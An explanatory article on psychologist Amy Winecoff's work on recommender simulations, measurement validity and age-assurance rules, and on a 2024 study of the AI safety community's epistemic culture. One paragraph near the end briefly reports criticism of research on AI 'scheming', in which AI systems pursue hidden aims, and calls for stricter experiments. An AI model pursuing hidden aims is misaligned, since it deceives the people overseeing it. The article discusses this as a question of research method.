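# Amy Winecoff on AI safety as an epistemic culture and on AI governance

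## Winecoff's career and her work on simulation and measurement

Amy Winecoff is a psychologist and former data scientist who studies how organizations and communities shape artificial intelligence (AI). She wrote "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" with Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, and the journal *First Monday* published it in April 2024. The study examined the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning the practices and shared assumptions by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. It drew attention because it studied this community at a time when the community's concerns were reaching governments.

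AI safety is the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The 2024 study mainly covers the part of the field shaped by effective altruism and concern about existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good. Many effective altruists hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI ethics is research and advocacy on documented, present-day harms of AI, such as bias, discrimination and wrongful arrest.

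### From psychology to technology policy

Winecoff calls her path to these subjects very indirect. She took a degree in art and then a PhD in psychology and neuroscience at Duke University. There she studied the brain mechanisms behind motivation, emotion and decision-making, and how they go wrong in conditions such as eating disorders, as she recalled in the Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Center for Democracy & Technology Amy Winecoff*. She was also an assistant professor at Bard College, according to her Knight-Georgetown Institute staff biography, *Amy Winecoff*. After leaving academia, she worked as a data scientist for e-commerce companies, where she built recommender systems, which pick the products to show each customer.

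She came back to research at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), where she studied how culture and organization shape young AI and blockchain companies. By early 2024 she had moved to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that advocates for civil rights and civil liberties online. In March 2026 she became senior technologist at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a Georgetown University center that connects independent research with technology policy (*KGI welcomes Amy Winecoff as Senior Technologist*, 2026).

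Winecoff told the Siegel Family Endowment that when her teams in industry met an ethical difficulty, the problem was more often organizational than technical. A team member who wanted to reduce a risk could get nowhere if the company had no process for raising it during product development. Academic remedies also frustrated her, because using them could mean reading several papers and reimplementing their mathematics in the middle of a development cycle. She sees the collapse of the energy company Enron in the same way, as the result of small unethical and illegal steps that accumulated, and thinks different executives under the same pressures would probably have behaved much as the real ones did. She presents this view as based on her own experience, and her later studies of startups, AI documentation and chatbot risks for people with eating disorders examine it with more evidence.

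### Simulated users and simulated recommendations

At Princeton, Winecoff first worked on another problem from her time in industry. Critics suspect recommender systems of creating filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of material that fits what they already like. A bubble would form over many rounds of use, so researchers can learn little about how it formed from a snapshot of a platform, and experiments on real users raise ethical problems. Many researchers therefore simulate the process on a computer.

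Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, surveyed 15 such simulations and found that the researchers behind 12 of them had built their own software. The team, which also included Matthew Sun and Arvind Narayanan, offered a free shared package instead. In it, a user is a list of numbers giving the strength of that user's taste for each attribute, and an item is a list giving how much of each attribute it has. By default the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds them up to get a score. A user with a taste of 0.8 for comedy and 0.2 for horror would score a pure comedy at 0.8 and an even mix of the two at 0.5. The program keeps users' actual tastes apart from the system's estimates of them. Each round then has five steps:

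1. The system estimates how much each user would like each item.
2. It shows each user a set of items, usually the ones with the highest estimates, sometimes with a few random ones mixed in.
3. Each user picks from that set according to actual tastes, which the system cannot see.
4. The system records the choices and updates its internal state.
5. The program updates its measurements, such as how far users' choices overlap.

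The loop then repeats, and the system learns from choices that its own earlier recommendations have limited. Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt argued in 2018 that this feedback makes people's behavior more alike than their tastes warrant. Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt their simulation in T-RECS from the published description. The team added ten new items at each of 100 steps and ran 400 trials for each of six recommenders, including a random one and an "ideal" one that had access to everyone's true tastes. To measure sameness, Chaney's team had paired similar users and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that either had chosen. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, score 5/15, or one third. The rerun broadly reproduced the original result. Systems that retrained at every step made users much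 more alike, relative to the ideal recommender, than systems that trained once.

The team also reproduced a simulation by Sharad Goel and colleagues of how posts spread on Twitter, using networks of one million users instead of the original 25 million. In both versions, about one post in a thousand became popular under the settings that best fitted real Twitter data. Lucherini and colleagues were attempting conceptual replication, their term for testing whether a finding holds when someone else implements the same idea in a slightly different way, and both findings held by that standard.

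Lucherini and colleagues next changed an assumption from Chaney's simulation, in which new items came from a fixed source. They had content creators produce the items and let each creator shift toward whatever users had just picked. Creators who began with varied output ended up making a narrow range of things. This happened under every recommender, even the random one, so the rule that creators follow feedback was probably enough to cause the narrowing. Popularity-based and social recommenders narrowed creators more than the others did. The team declined to call the result harmful, since a creator who specializes may be learning what an audience wants.

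The new setup also exposed a weakness in the Jaccard index. Suppose two viewers each keep watching only their own favorite creator, and the two creators' content becomes more similar. The viewers are now watching more similar things, but their index stays at zero because they still have no items in common.

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by the same four researchers, focuses on measurement. It proposes judging simulations by the standards of laboratory experiments. An experiment need not resemble the world. Thomas Schelling's model of neighborhood segregation looks nothing like a real city, but it shows that a preference for similar neighbors is enough to produce segregation. An experiment must, however, define its variables clearly, and the four researchers found that the filter bubble literature did this poorly.

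They compared four simulations. In two, including Chaney's, researchers blamed algorithms, while in the other two they blamed users' own preferences and behavior. But the researchers had measured different things. Chaney's team asked whether users become more like each other. Guy Aridor and colleagues mainly asked whether each user's own consumption narrows over time, and found that recommendations can prevent this. When Aridor's team also compared users with each other, they got a result like Chaney's. Both findings can be true, because a recommender may broaden what each person watches while steering everyone toward the same things.

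Their most striking example came from their own mistake. In rebuilding Chaney's simulation, they at first paired users by their true tastes, which stay fixed, whereas Chaney's team paired them by the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes, which changes with each retraining. The two versions differ by one line of code among hundreds. With Chaney's pairing, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, but with the other pairing, two standard types of recommender made them less alike. This is probably because an ideal recommender sends two people with nearly the same tastes nearly the same items, so any less accurate system seems to add variety.

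The example shows that a study's main conclusion can depend on a choice few readers would notice, though one measure in one model cannot show how common the problem is. It does not refute Chaney, because Winecoff and colleagues consider both pairings reasonable. The replications also took months of trial and error, partly because the team had chosen to work without the original code. They recommended open code and a few core metrics that most studies would include. T-RECS itself was only a partial remedy, because it standardized the simulation machinery but its developers deliberately supplied few metrics and expected researchers to write their own.

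*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) reports that researchers still use simulation to study how recommender systems and their users change over time. Its list of the environments they have tried includes rivals of T-RECS, such as RecLab and RecSim NG, but not T-RECS itself.

### Constructs and validity

Deciding how to pair simulated users is a small instance of a problem that psychologists have faced for generations. Much of what they study is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. Winecoff gives the example of sadness. A brain scan does not establish whether someone feels sad, so a researcher needs an operationalization, a definition in measurable terms, such as asking people to rate how sad a picture makes them on a scale of one to five. Validity is how well the measurement reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Reliability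 is a separate requirement, roughly that the instrument gives consistent results.

In March 2024 Winecoff and Miranda Bogen applied these ideas to AI in a CDT report, "Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements". Fairness and transparency are constructs too, so a company that reports a fairness score should give readers some reason to think the score measures fairness. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) cited the report a year later in comments to a California working group on AI.

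Winecoff explained the reasoning to the Siegel Family Endowment using the example of teacher quality. Students' ratings are easy to collect but only partly valid as a measure of quality, because students often prefer less demanding teachers, and one who shows films all the time may be very popular.

AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can fail in more obvious ways. Some fairness benchmarks check whether a language model rates one word as more probable than another in a sentence that touches on a stereotype. If a model rates "mother" as more probable than "father" in a sentence about cooking dinner for the children, it may have absorbed a social bias. Winecoff pointed to an item that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had found in one such benchmark, in which a civil servant is either a "bureaucrat" or a "bee keeper" at heart. No stereotype contrasts bureaucrats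 with beekeepers, so the model's choice has no bearing on fairness. Winecoff calls this kind of inspection a sniff test. It needs no statistics but catches only obvious failures, and a benchmark full of plausible items could still predict nothing about how a deployed system treats people.

Her example of resume-screening software deals with that harder case. An auditor might ask whether the software is equally accurate for men and women, or whether companies that use it are equally likely to hire men and women, and the answers can differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group is qualified, and the software misjudges ten people in each group. It is 90% accurate for both. If all ten mistakes about women reject qualified candidates, and all ten about men pass unqualified ones, 60 men and 40 women get through. Winecoff adds that factors outside the model, such as the user interface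 and connections to other companies' software, can also affect outcomes. She therefore treats accuracy as a proxy for real-world outcomes, which still need to be checked directly.

Outcomes are also hard to measure. They arrive late, and hiring rates depend on much besides the software, including who applies. Someone also has to decide which outcome matters. Winecoff notes that one technologist may understand equality as equal access to a product and another as equally good results from it, and that a concrete definition shows what a company is not prioritizing.

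Other researchers have since raised the same concern on a larger scale. The position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) questions whether anyone knows precisely what many current AI tests measure. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offer rigorous evaluations. Their review supports Winecoff and Bogen's diagnosis. The underlying idea comes from outside AI, and *Simulation as Experiment* had already drawn on a 1955 paper on construct validity by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

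### Age checks and the Meta settlement

At the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Winecoff has applied these questions to rules for protecting children online. Her main subject there is age assurance, the process of determining whether a user is old enough for a service or feature. In *Age Assurance Rules* (2026), Winecoff and Alissa Cooper gave regulators 15 recommendations. They argue that a law should aim to reduce harm measurably, such as by reducing the number of nights when notifications interrupt sleep, rather than to keep out every underage user, which would require intrusive checks on everyone. They also argue that knowing a user's age protects no one unless the company is required to act on it.

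Winecoff and Cooper ask regulators to set limits on two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of underage users whom a system lets in, and the false rejection rate is the share of eligible users whom it turns away. A regulator who punishes only false acceptances gives companies a reason to turn away adults. Winecoff and Cooper also want accuracy figures for a company's whole system as well as for each method, because a determined minor may try every method. If three methods each wrongly accept 5% of minors, a minor who tries all three has about a 14% chance of getting through, assuming that the errors are independent.

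Companies would have to publish their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and independent assessors would verify the results. This proposal applies the distinction from T-RECS to regulation. The two authors generally prefer conceptual replication to rerunning a company's own code on its own data, because it protects users' privacy and better tests whether the result is robust.

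New York's attorney general issued final rules of this kind in July 2026. In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, Winecoff praised the rules' independent certification and criticized their lack of an accuracy standard for false rejections. She also objected to a requirement that systems detect 98% of attempts to get around them. The detection rate depends on which tricks the tester tries and how often, since a system might catch nearly every printed photograph but miss most borrowed IDs. She would replace the number with a qualitative duty to guard against the most common tricks. That avoids false precision but gives companies more room to argue about whether they have complied.

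Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, announced in August 2026, may be the largest test of this approach. Fortune (2026) reported, while the deal still awaited court approval, that its terms for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook include a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor for five years. Peter Chapman and Winecoff then wrote a brief, "After the Settlement". According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's summary, it makes nine recommendations for overseeing whether the protections measurably reduce risks to young people.

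An auditor could confirm that Meta had turned on the nighttime block for every teenage account without knowing whether anyone slept better, because some teenagers will move to another app or pass as adults. Finding out would require measuring sleep and separating the block's effect from everything else that changed, which is difficult when the protections reach teenagers across the country at the same time. Much therefore depends on the auditor, who will set or approve the metrics, as the institute noted in *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The public will see only non-confidential summaries, so outside researchers may be unable to check the measurements.

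## The 2024 study of how the AI safety field produces and spreads knowledge

Winecoff joined the study of the AI safety field while she was at Princeton. A seminar notice from Princeton CITP lists her as one of four collaborators of Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who had earlier studied China's social credit system. Ahmed has since done most of the public explaining of the study, so the interview remarks below are hers alone.

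The five researchers asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself through "social, intellectual, and organizational practices". Answering this would help explain how people come to hold and pass on claims about dangerous AI without settling whether those claims are true, though the researchers consider understanding the culture crucial to judging them.

### The FTX Future Fund

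Ahmed explained the timing of the study in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting people at AI events who worried about superhuman machines. They were a tight cluster, well placed in the industry but outside the mainstream. Then in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed expected the money to boost this community.

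Some of the money went to computer science professors outside the movement, who used grants to buy out a semester's teaching and do research instead. Ahmed says they saw the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. The fund also built up the movement's own institutions. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a critical essay, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and roughly $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar programs. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, advised the fund and had ties to the organizations that received this money.

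FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund dissolved. Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors what their work would be worth if the whole community disappeared within a year. They thought the work would still show how AI hype cycles work and how people come to build careers around beliefs they have barely questioned, but the community grew instead of disappearing.

To find out who did AI safety work, the team first looked at the Future Fund, Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. This was a sensible place to start because the field has no membership list, but a search that starts from an effective altruist funder is likely to find effective altruists near the center of the field.

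### Epistemic culture and epistemic community

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term "epistemic culture" in a 1999 book comparing particle physics with molecular biology. The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds and spent much of their effort on understanding their detectors' errors. The biologists worked at small benches and, when a procedure failed, tended to vary it and try again. Both groups did careful science but differed on what it takes to settle a question. Studying AI safety this way means asking what its members read, where they publish and whose judgment they trust. Ahmed's own model is the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s and asked what people were doing when they said they were doing AI.

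The term "epistemic community" comes instead from political science, where Peter Haas used it in 1992 for networks of experts who advise governments. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies his definition to AI researchers in general, as "professionals with recognised expertise" who have an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The 2024 study uses a looser definition, a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition can include an undergraduate who posts on a forum, whom Haas's would exclude, so researchers can follow how people like her come to be recognized as experts.

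The study's central thesis is that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". These communities shared an interest in effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most things people can. Members deliberately work to enlarge their field, which they call "field-building". The five researchers argue that field-building and producing knowledge reinforce each other, because new members write the research and forecasts that give others a reason to join.

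Ahmed's interviews give some support for the merger. She found that members often came from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's work on effective altruism. But she also kept meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community. If such people are common, the community may depend more on companionship, vocabulary and funding than on agreed doctrine, and "clearly defined shared values" may be too strong a description.

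*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography that involved observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The study's five researchers more modestly call their result an initial landscape. Such public material shows what a community writes and rewards, but reveals much less about what its members say in private. The team also chose to describe one community in depth and leave out others, so readers cannot tell from the study alone which habits are peculiar to AI safety. For instance, computer scientists in many fields also circulate papers before peer review.

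### Web forums and career advice

The study covers four "sites," or kinds of activity, in the epistemic culture. The first is online community-building through web forums and career advising.

On the forums, people publish research and argue about it without formal peer review. Ahmed says that members feel such urgency that they build on each other's work very quickly. On LessWrong, one of the main forums, readers vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma, so a newcomer with a good argument can get a hearing without a degree or university post. But the voters are mostly people who already take part, so a post can do well without scrutiny from a skeptical specialist. *Epistemic Norms* identifies the reliance on trust and reputation as one of the study's main observations. In response, it proposes formal rules, such as mandatory public sharing of research materials, so that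 outsiders can challenge the community's claims.

Ahmed's example of a career adviser is 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization whose job board sorts vacancies by the problem they address. For AI risk, the board has pointed readers to jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later also at Microsoft and the UK government.

80,000 Hours compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how much good solving them would do, whether extra work would make progress, and how few people are working on them. Neglectedness matters because the tenth person to enter a field can usually add more than the ten-thousandth. In its early years, AI safety looked strong on all three criteria, since many people worked on AI ethics and almost nobody worked on existential risk from AI. Ahmed objects that the problem is no longer neglected because so much money has arrived. By these criteria,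 the case for sending one more person into the field should weaken as the field grows, unless the danger comes to look larger or easier to reduce.

### Forecasting

AI forecasters estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, or how likely a catastrophe is. In forecasting generally, people earn a reputation by being right. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Over many questions, the score distinguishes skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

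This works for elections but poorly for the questions that matter most to AI safety. Nobody can score a forecast about the end of the century for decades, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Forecasters must then rely on their record with shorter-term questions or on how persuasive their reasoning is. People in the field know about this difficulty. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda that ranks open questions by importance and feasibility, includes the question of how effective long-term forecasting of AI progress can be. It also covers how to guard forecasts that might do harm if they spread.

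Forecasts also influence careers. A student who expects AGI within five years has reason to skip a long doctorate and look for a job at an AI lab now. Ahmed wonders what people with timelines of three to five years will say once those years have passed. The practice of estimating "p(doom)", the probability that AI will end in disaster, has also reached the US Senate. Hendrix described a forum at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked each participant for theirs.

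### Safety research

Much of the research concerns alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Ahmed breaks the task into steps: identifying the values, encoding them in a system, and testing whether the system keeps to them in varied circumstances.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), an example from outside the study, illustrates what can count as a good contribution. Its appendix has an "X-Risk Sheet", a questionnaire on which researchers explain how their work reduces existential risk from AI. The team answered that automated forecasts could help legislatures, regulators and company managers make better decisions, and that this would lower the risk of conflicts that speed up the weaponization of AI. They said the work acts against that danger only "diffusely". For this to work, officials would have to get better forecasts, use them,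 avoid conflicts as a result, and thereby slow an arms race. Each of these steps is plausible but would need its own evidence.

Ahmed says it is hard to point to measurable signs that AI safety research has made systems safer. Safety, like fairness, is a construct, and Winecoff and Bogen raised a similar problem about fairness scores. Ahmed does see value in some narrower technical work, such as watermarking, which would let a teacher detect that ChatGPT had written an essay. She doubts that such ordinary work on a company's product needs to be presented as saving the future.

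Researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they left behind academia's burdens and perhaps some of its strengths.

### Prize competitions

In a prize competition, a funder names a problem, offers money and chooses judges. One example, which is not from the study, is the competition Sourbut and Jacobson announced for the Future of Life Foundation in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*. The foundation wanted methods for using AI to build reliable knowledge bases, tested on real cases. It set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and said that winners might get offers of further paid work. The announcement appeared on LessWrong and then on an audio feed limited to posts with at least 30 karma.

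In a competition, the funder pays only for the entries it likes, while everyone who enters spends time on its question. Entrants can show their skills without first finding an employer, and the funder finds out whom to hire. Competitions can bring in new ideas, but the funder still decides which question is worth asking and what counts as a good answer.

### From a campus group to an AI company

The study opens with an imaginary computer science student at an American research university who is interested in the ethical consequences of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence* and finds online forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. Their discussions of how to do the most good persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk. She takes a job at a technology company, where she builds large language models, and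 in her spare time she reads papers on the forums about how to make them safer. She realizes that the community that influenced her biggest decisions is also shaping how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

No step in this story is sinister or unusual. Students join clubs and ask the people they meet there for career advice. But at each step the student encounters the same books, arguments and people, so she has few chances to hear a well-informed objection. She would read forecasts suggesting that the matter is urgent, and a prize might pay for her first project. Once she works at a laboratory, the next student can ask her for advice.

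Reporting from the period makes the sketch believable. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). One new fellowship could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus tens of thousands in expenses. The grantmaker also gave more than $1.5 million to start an initiative on existential risks at Stanford. The article, reprinted from the Washington Post, is probably the Post journalism that Ahmed says her team's work partly inspired, so it adds facts about money but is not entirely independent confirmation.

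Campus groups still recruit students. In April 2026, 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* described the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students talked about their career plans.

### Influence beyond the community

The five researchers argue that the community keeps its influence because its members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. Ahmed says that companies have set up alignment teams, students have asked for alignment courses, and the National Science Foundation has offered about $20 million for safety research. Ahmed adds that the community has its own think tanks and polling organizations, which supply journalists and officials with figures such as the share of people who think AI will kill everyone.

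People often ask Ahmed whether this distorts the institutions involved. She answers that the community uses philanthropy, think tanks and polls as they were designed to be used. She is more interested in how quickly established institutions took up the ideas, which she reads as a sign that those institutions are fragile.

Some of the influence in Washington came through staff. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Fellows in one program, Horizon, went to offices including the Defense Department, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Ahmed also connects the community's fear of AI-made bioweapons with President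 Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defense. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

It is harder to say how much the community caused. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Ahmed says many skeptics became worried when they saw what it could do. She also thinks the ideas would not have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. Both may be true, but a description of one community cannot show how much each factor contributed.

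Incomplete disclosure makes influence harder to trace. When Ahmed first presented the work at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry must. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had instead found forum posts advising people to play down a project's link with effective altruism. A few such posts don't show a general practice, but they do mean that an organization's public description may omit an important connection.

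### The special issue and its reviewers

The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. An earlier version seems to have circulated as "Building the epistemic community of AI safety", a title that *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) still cites.

Burrell told Hendrix that the issue began with papers that could not get published. A conference had rejected one of her own after some useful reviews, and she asked around and found other unpublished work about power in AI. She and Metcalf asked the contributors what earlier reviewers had said, and the contributors then reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf called the process unusual and said he was a little proud of it. Many of the earlier reviewers had objected that a paper was too negative about a community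 or generalized too much about it. Metcalf thought these objections were unfair to empirical work, and blamed norms in computing that limit how critical researchers can be. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) go further and argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to constrain what mainstream computer science can publish.

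Their explanation may be right, but "generalizes too much" is also an ordinary scholarly objection, and contributors who have all received it may be slow to raise it against each other. As in the AI safety forums, people with a shared outlook were judging one another's work, although the editors could also draw on comments from earlier outside reviewers.

First Monday is closing. In February 2026, internet researchers on a mailing list, including Kruse (2026) in *First Monday shutting down after 30 years*, mourned the journal, which had charged neither authors nor readers. Several offered to help save it.

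### The unpublished study of alignment work

For a second study, the same five people interviewed people who work on alignment. They asked what the work involves day to day and how anyone knows whether it is succeeding. Ahmed has said that most of her interviewees were very earnest, and that some did not identify as effective altruists or believe in longtermism. Interviews can reveal private motives and doubts that forum posts leave out, so this study could test how much the members of this supposedly single community agree.

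It seems not to have been published. The Science & Justice Research Center's announcement of Ahmed's May 2025 talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), still advertised "preliminary findings". The talk's subtitle referred to the rise of an "epistemic monoculture", a stronger term than the "epistemic community" of the 2024 thesis. Ahmed has since published on alignment with other co-authors. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can list every possible use and output of a general-purpose model, so a fully aligned end state is out of reach.

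## AI safety and AI ethics: the study's critique, replies and later evidence

The 2024 study appeared during a quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts how the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson learned of the quarrel. In November 2022, soon after starting a year of safety work at OpenAI, Aaronson told an audience that only months earlier he had thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" were more or less synonyms. He had since found out that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean fronts in a Monty Python film.

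The study's five researchers give little space to the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. They note that people often frame the two as direct opponents, but they describe only AI safety in depth. They then review public criticism of AI safety and argue that the community remains influential despite it. A community can keep its influence even while losing arguments, as long as its members hold the relevant jobs and its funders keep paying.

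In 2026, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* summarized each side's criticisms of the other. Critics of AI safety say that its focus on unlikely but enormous disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that people, especially marginalized people, already suffer. Critics of AI ethics say that its calls for justice or inclusion, even when right, are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

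### Ahmed on disclosure and policymakers' time

In interviews, where she speaks for herself and not for Winecoff, Ahmed has made sharper claims than these.

One claim is that the AI safety community hides its ties to effective altruism. As evidence, Ahmed cites the forum posts that advised people to play them down. But some people do mention these ties openly. In October 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, guneyulasturker, wrote that AI safety emerged from the effective altruism community, though saying so carries little risk on a forum for effective altruists. Celia Ford provides a better counterexample. In a Transformer article criticizing AI safety's insularity, she told a general audience that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. A few examples aren't enough to tell how common disclosure is. That would require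 sampling organizations with such funding and counting how many mention it publicly.

Ahmed also told Hendrix that policymakers who give in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety may make policy that changes nothing. She gave the example of AI-assisted bioweapons, arguing that the information was already public and that the obstacle was the physical work. She said officials might therefore spend years preventing something that would never have happened, while neglecting problems that have proposed solutions that can be tested. On Overthink she added that prominent figures in the field should have to say publicly what everyone stands to lose if they are wrong.

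Speculative risks did get official attention. When the British government announced its 2023 AI Safety Summit, it focused on "frontier AI", which the Edinburgh Futures Institute describes as emerging and future systems not yet deployed. That same year, the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* noted that major companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, trace a similar influence in Brussels, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a leading voice on existential risk, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI.

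None of this shows that the attention was diverted from other harms. The European code belongs to the AI Act, which also regulates hiring software and other systems that worry AI ethics researchers. Testing Ahmed's claim would require comparing hearings, bills or staff time before and after existential risk became prominent, and she doesn't do this. She also would not discard all of the community's work. She agreed with a friend who thinks things could get very strange soon, and said that treating AI ethics as the opposite of AI safety had never made sense to her.

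### Origins and truth

An obvious objection to any study of this kind is that how people came to believe something does not settle whether it is true. A student who accepts evolution because she admired her biology teacher is still right about evolution. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief's truth by its origin the genetic fallacy.

The five researchers say only that people need to understand the culture to evaluate its claims, so they do not commit the genetic fallacy. Ahmed comes closer to it with "manufactured urgency", because she goes from explaining how the urgency arose to advising officials to discount it.

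The origins of people's beliefs do affect how much weight to give to their agreement. Suppose ten forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they have read the same books and talk to one another. By a standard statistical formula, their average is only as informative as that of about 1.8 independent forecasters (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). An outsider should therefore be much less certain of the group's average, but has no reason to think it is too high rather than too low.

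Ford reports a similar criticism from researchers worried about studies of "scheming", in which AI systems supposedly pursue hidden aims. They compared this work with the ape language research of 50 years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their animals did. They observed that most of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that already expected powerful AI soon. They wanted stricter experiments because they took the risk seriously. Outsiders can use a belief's social history in this way to decide what to check, ideally by having someone with different expectations repeat the test. The same advice applies to critics, since a scholar known for exposing AI hype may be slow to notice a real danger.

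### The missing comparison

Every research field has funders, training programs and prizes, so a reader might accept everything in the study and still ask how AI safety differs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite the five researchers' work as part of a recent effort to map AI safety and note that AI ethics has had no equivalent analysis. A commenter on Ford's article in Transformer asked how the AI safety community's insularity compares with that of universities, and doubted that universities would be less insular.

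The best answer is that some of AI safety's ties are unusually close. According to Ford, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and a tight circle of donors pays for many of the programs that train new researchers. Her example of personal ties is METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models and has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of another nonprofit, whose founder later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards center and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Ford concedes that academics often marry each other too, and she has no comparable figures for another field.

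Roytburg and Miller come closer to a real comparison. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. Papers that matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

They then looked at who wrote papers with whom among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set. Of these collaborations, 83.1% stayed within one field, compared with about 50% if two equally large groups mixed at random. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers. Both rates are lower than the combined one because a collaboration between the fields is counted in each field's total but only once in the combined total. The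 figures imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, stayed within one field.

By this measure, AI ethics is nearly as closed as AI safety, so working mainly with one's own side does little to distinguish the safety community. Any case that it is distinctive has to rest on its concentrated funding or its habit of publishing outside peer review.

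The 83.1% figure may also overstate the depth of the divide. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had matches from both keyword lists. The three percentages are consistent with a count of only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either assigned these mixed authors to a side or left them out.

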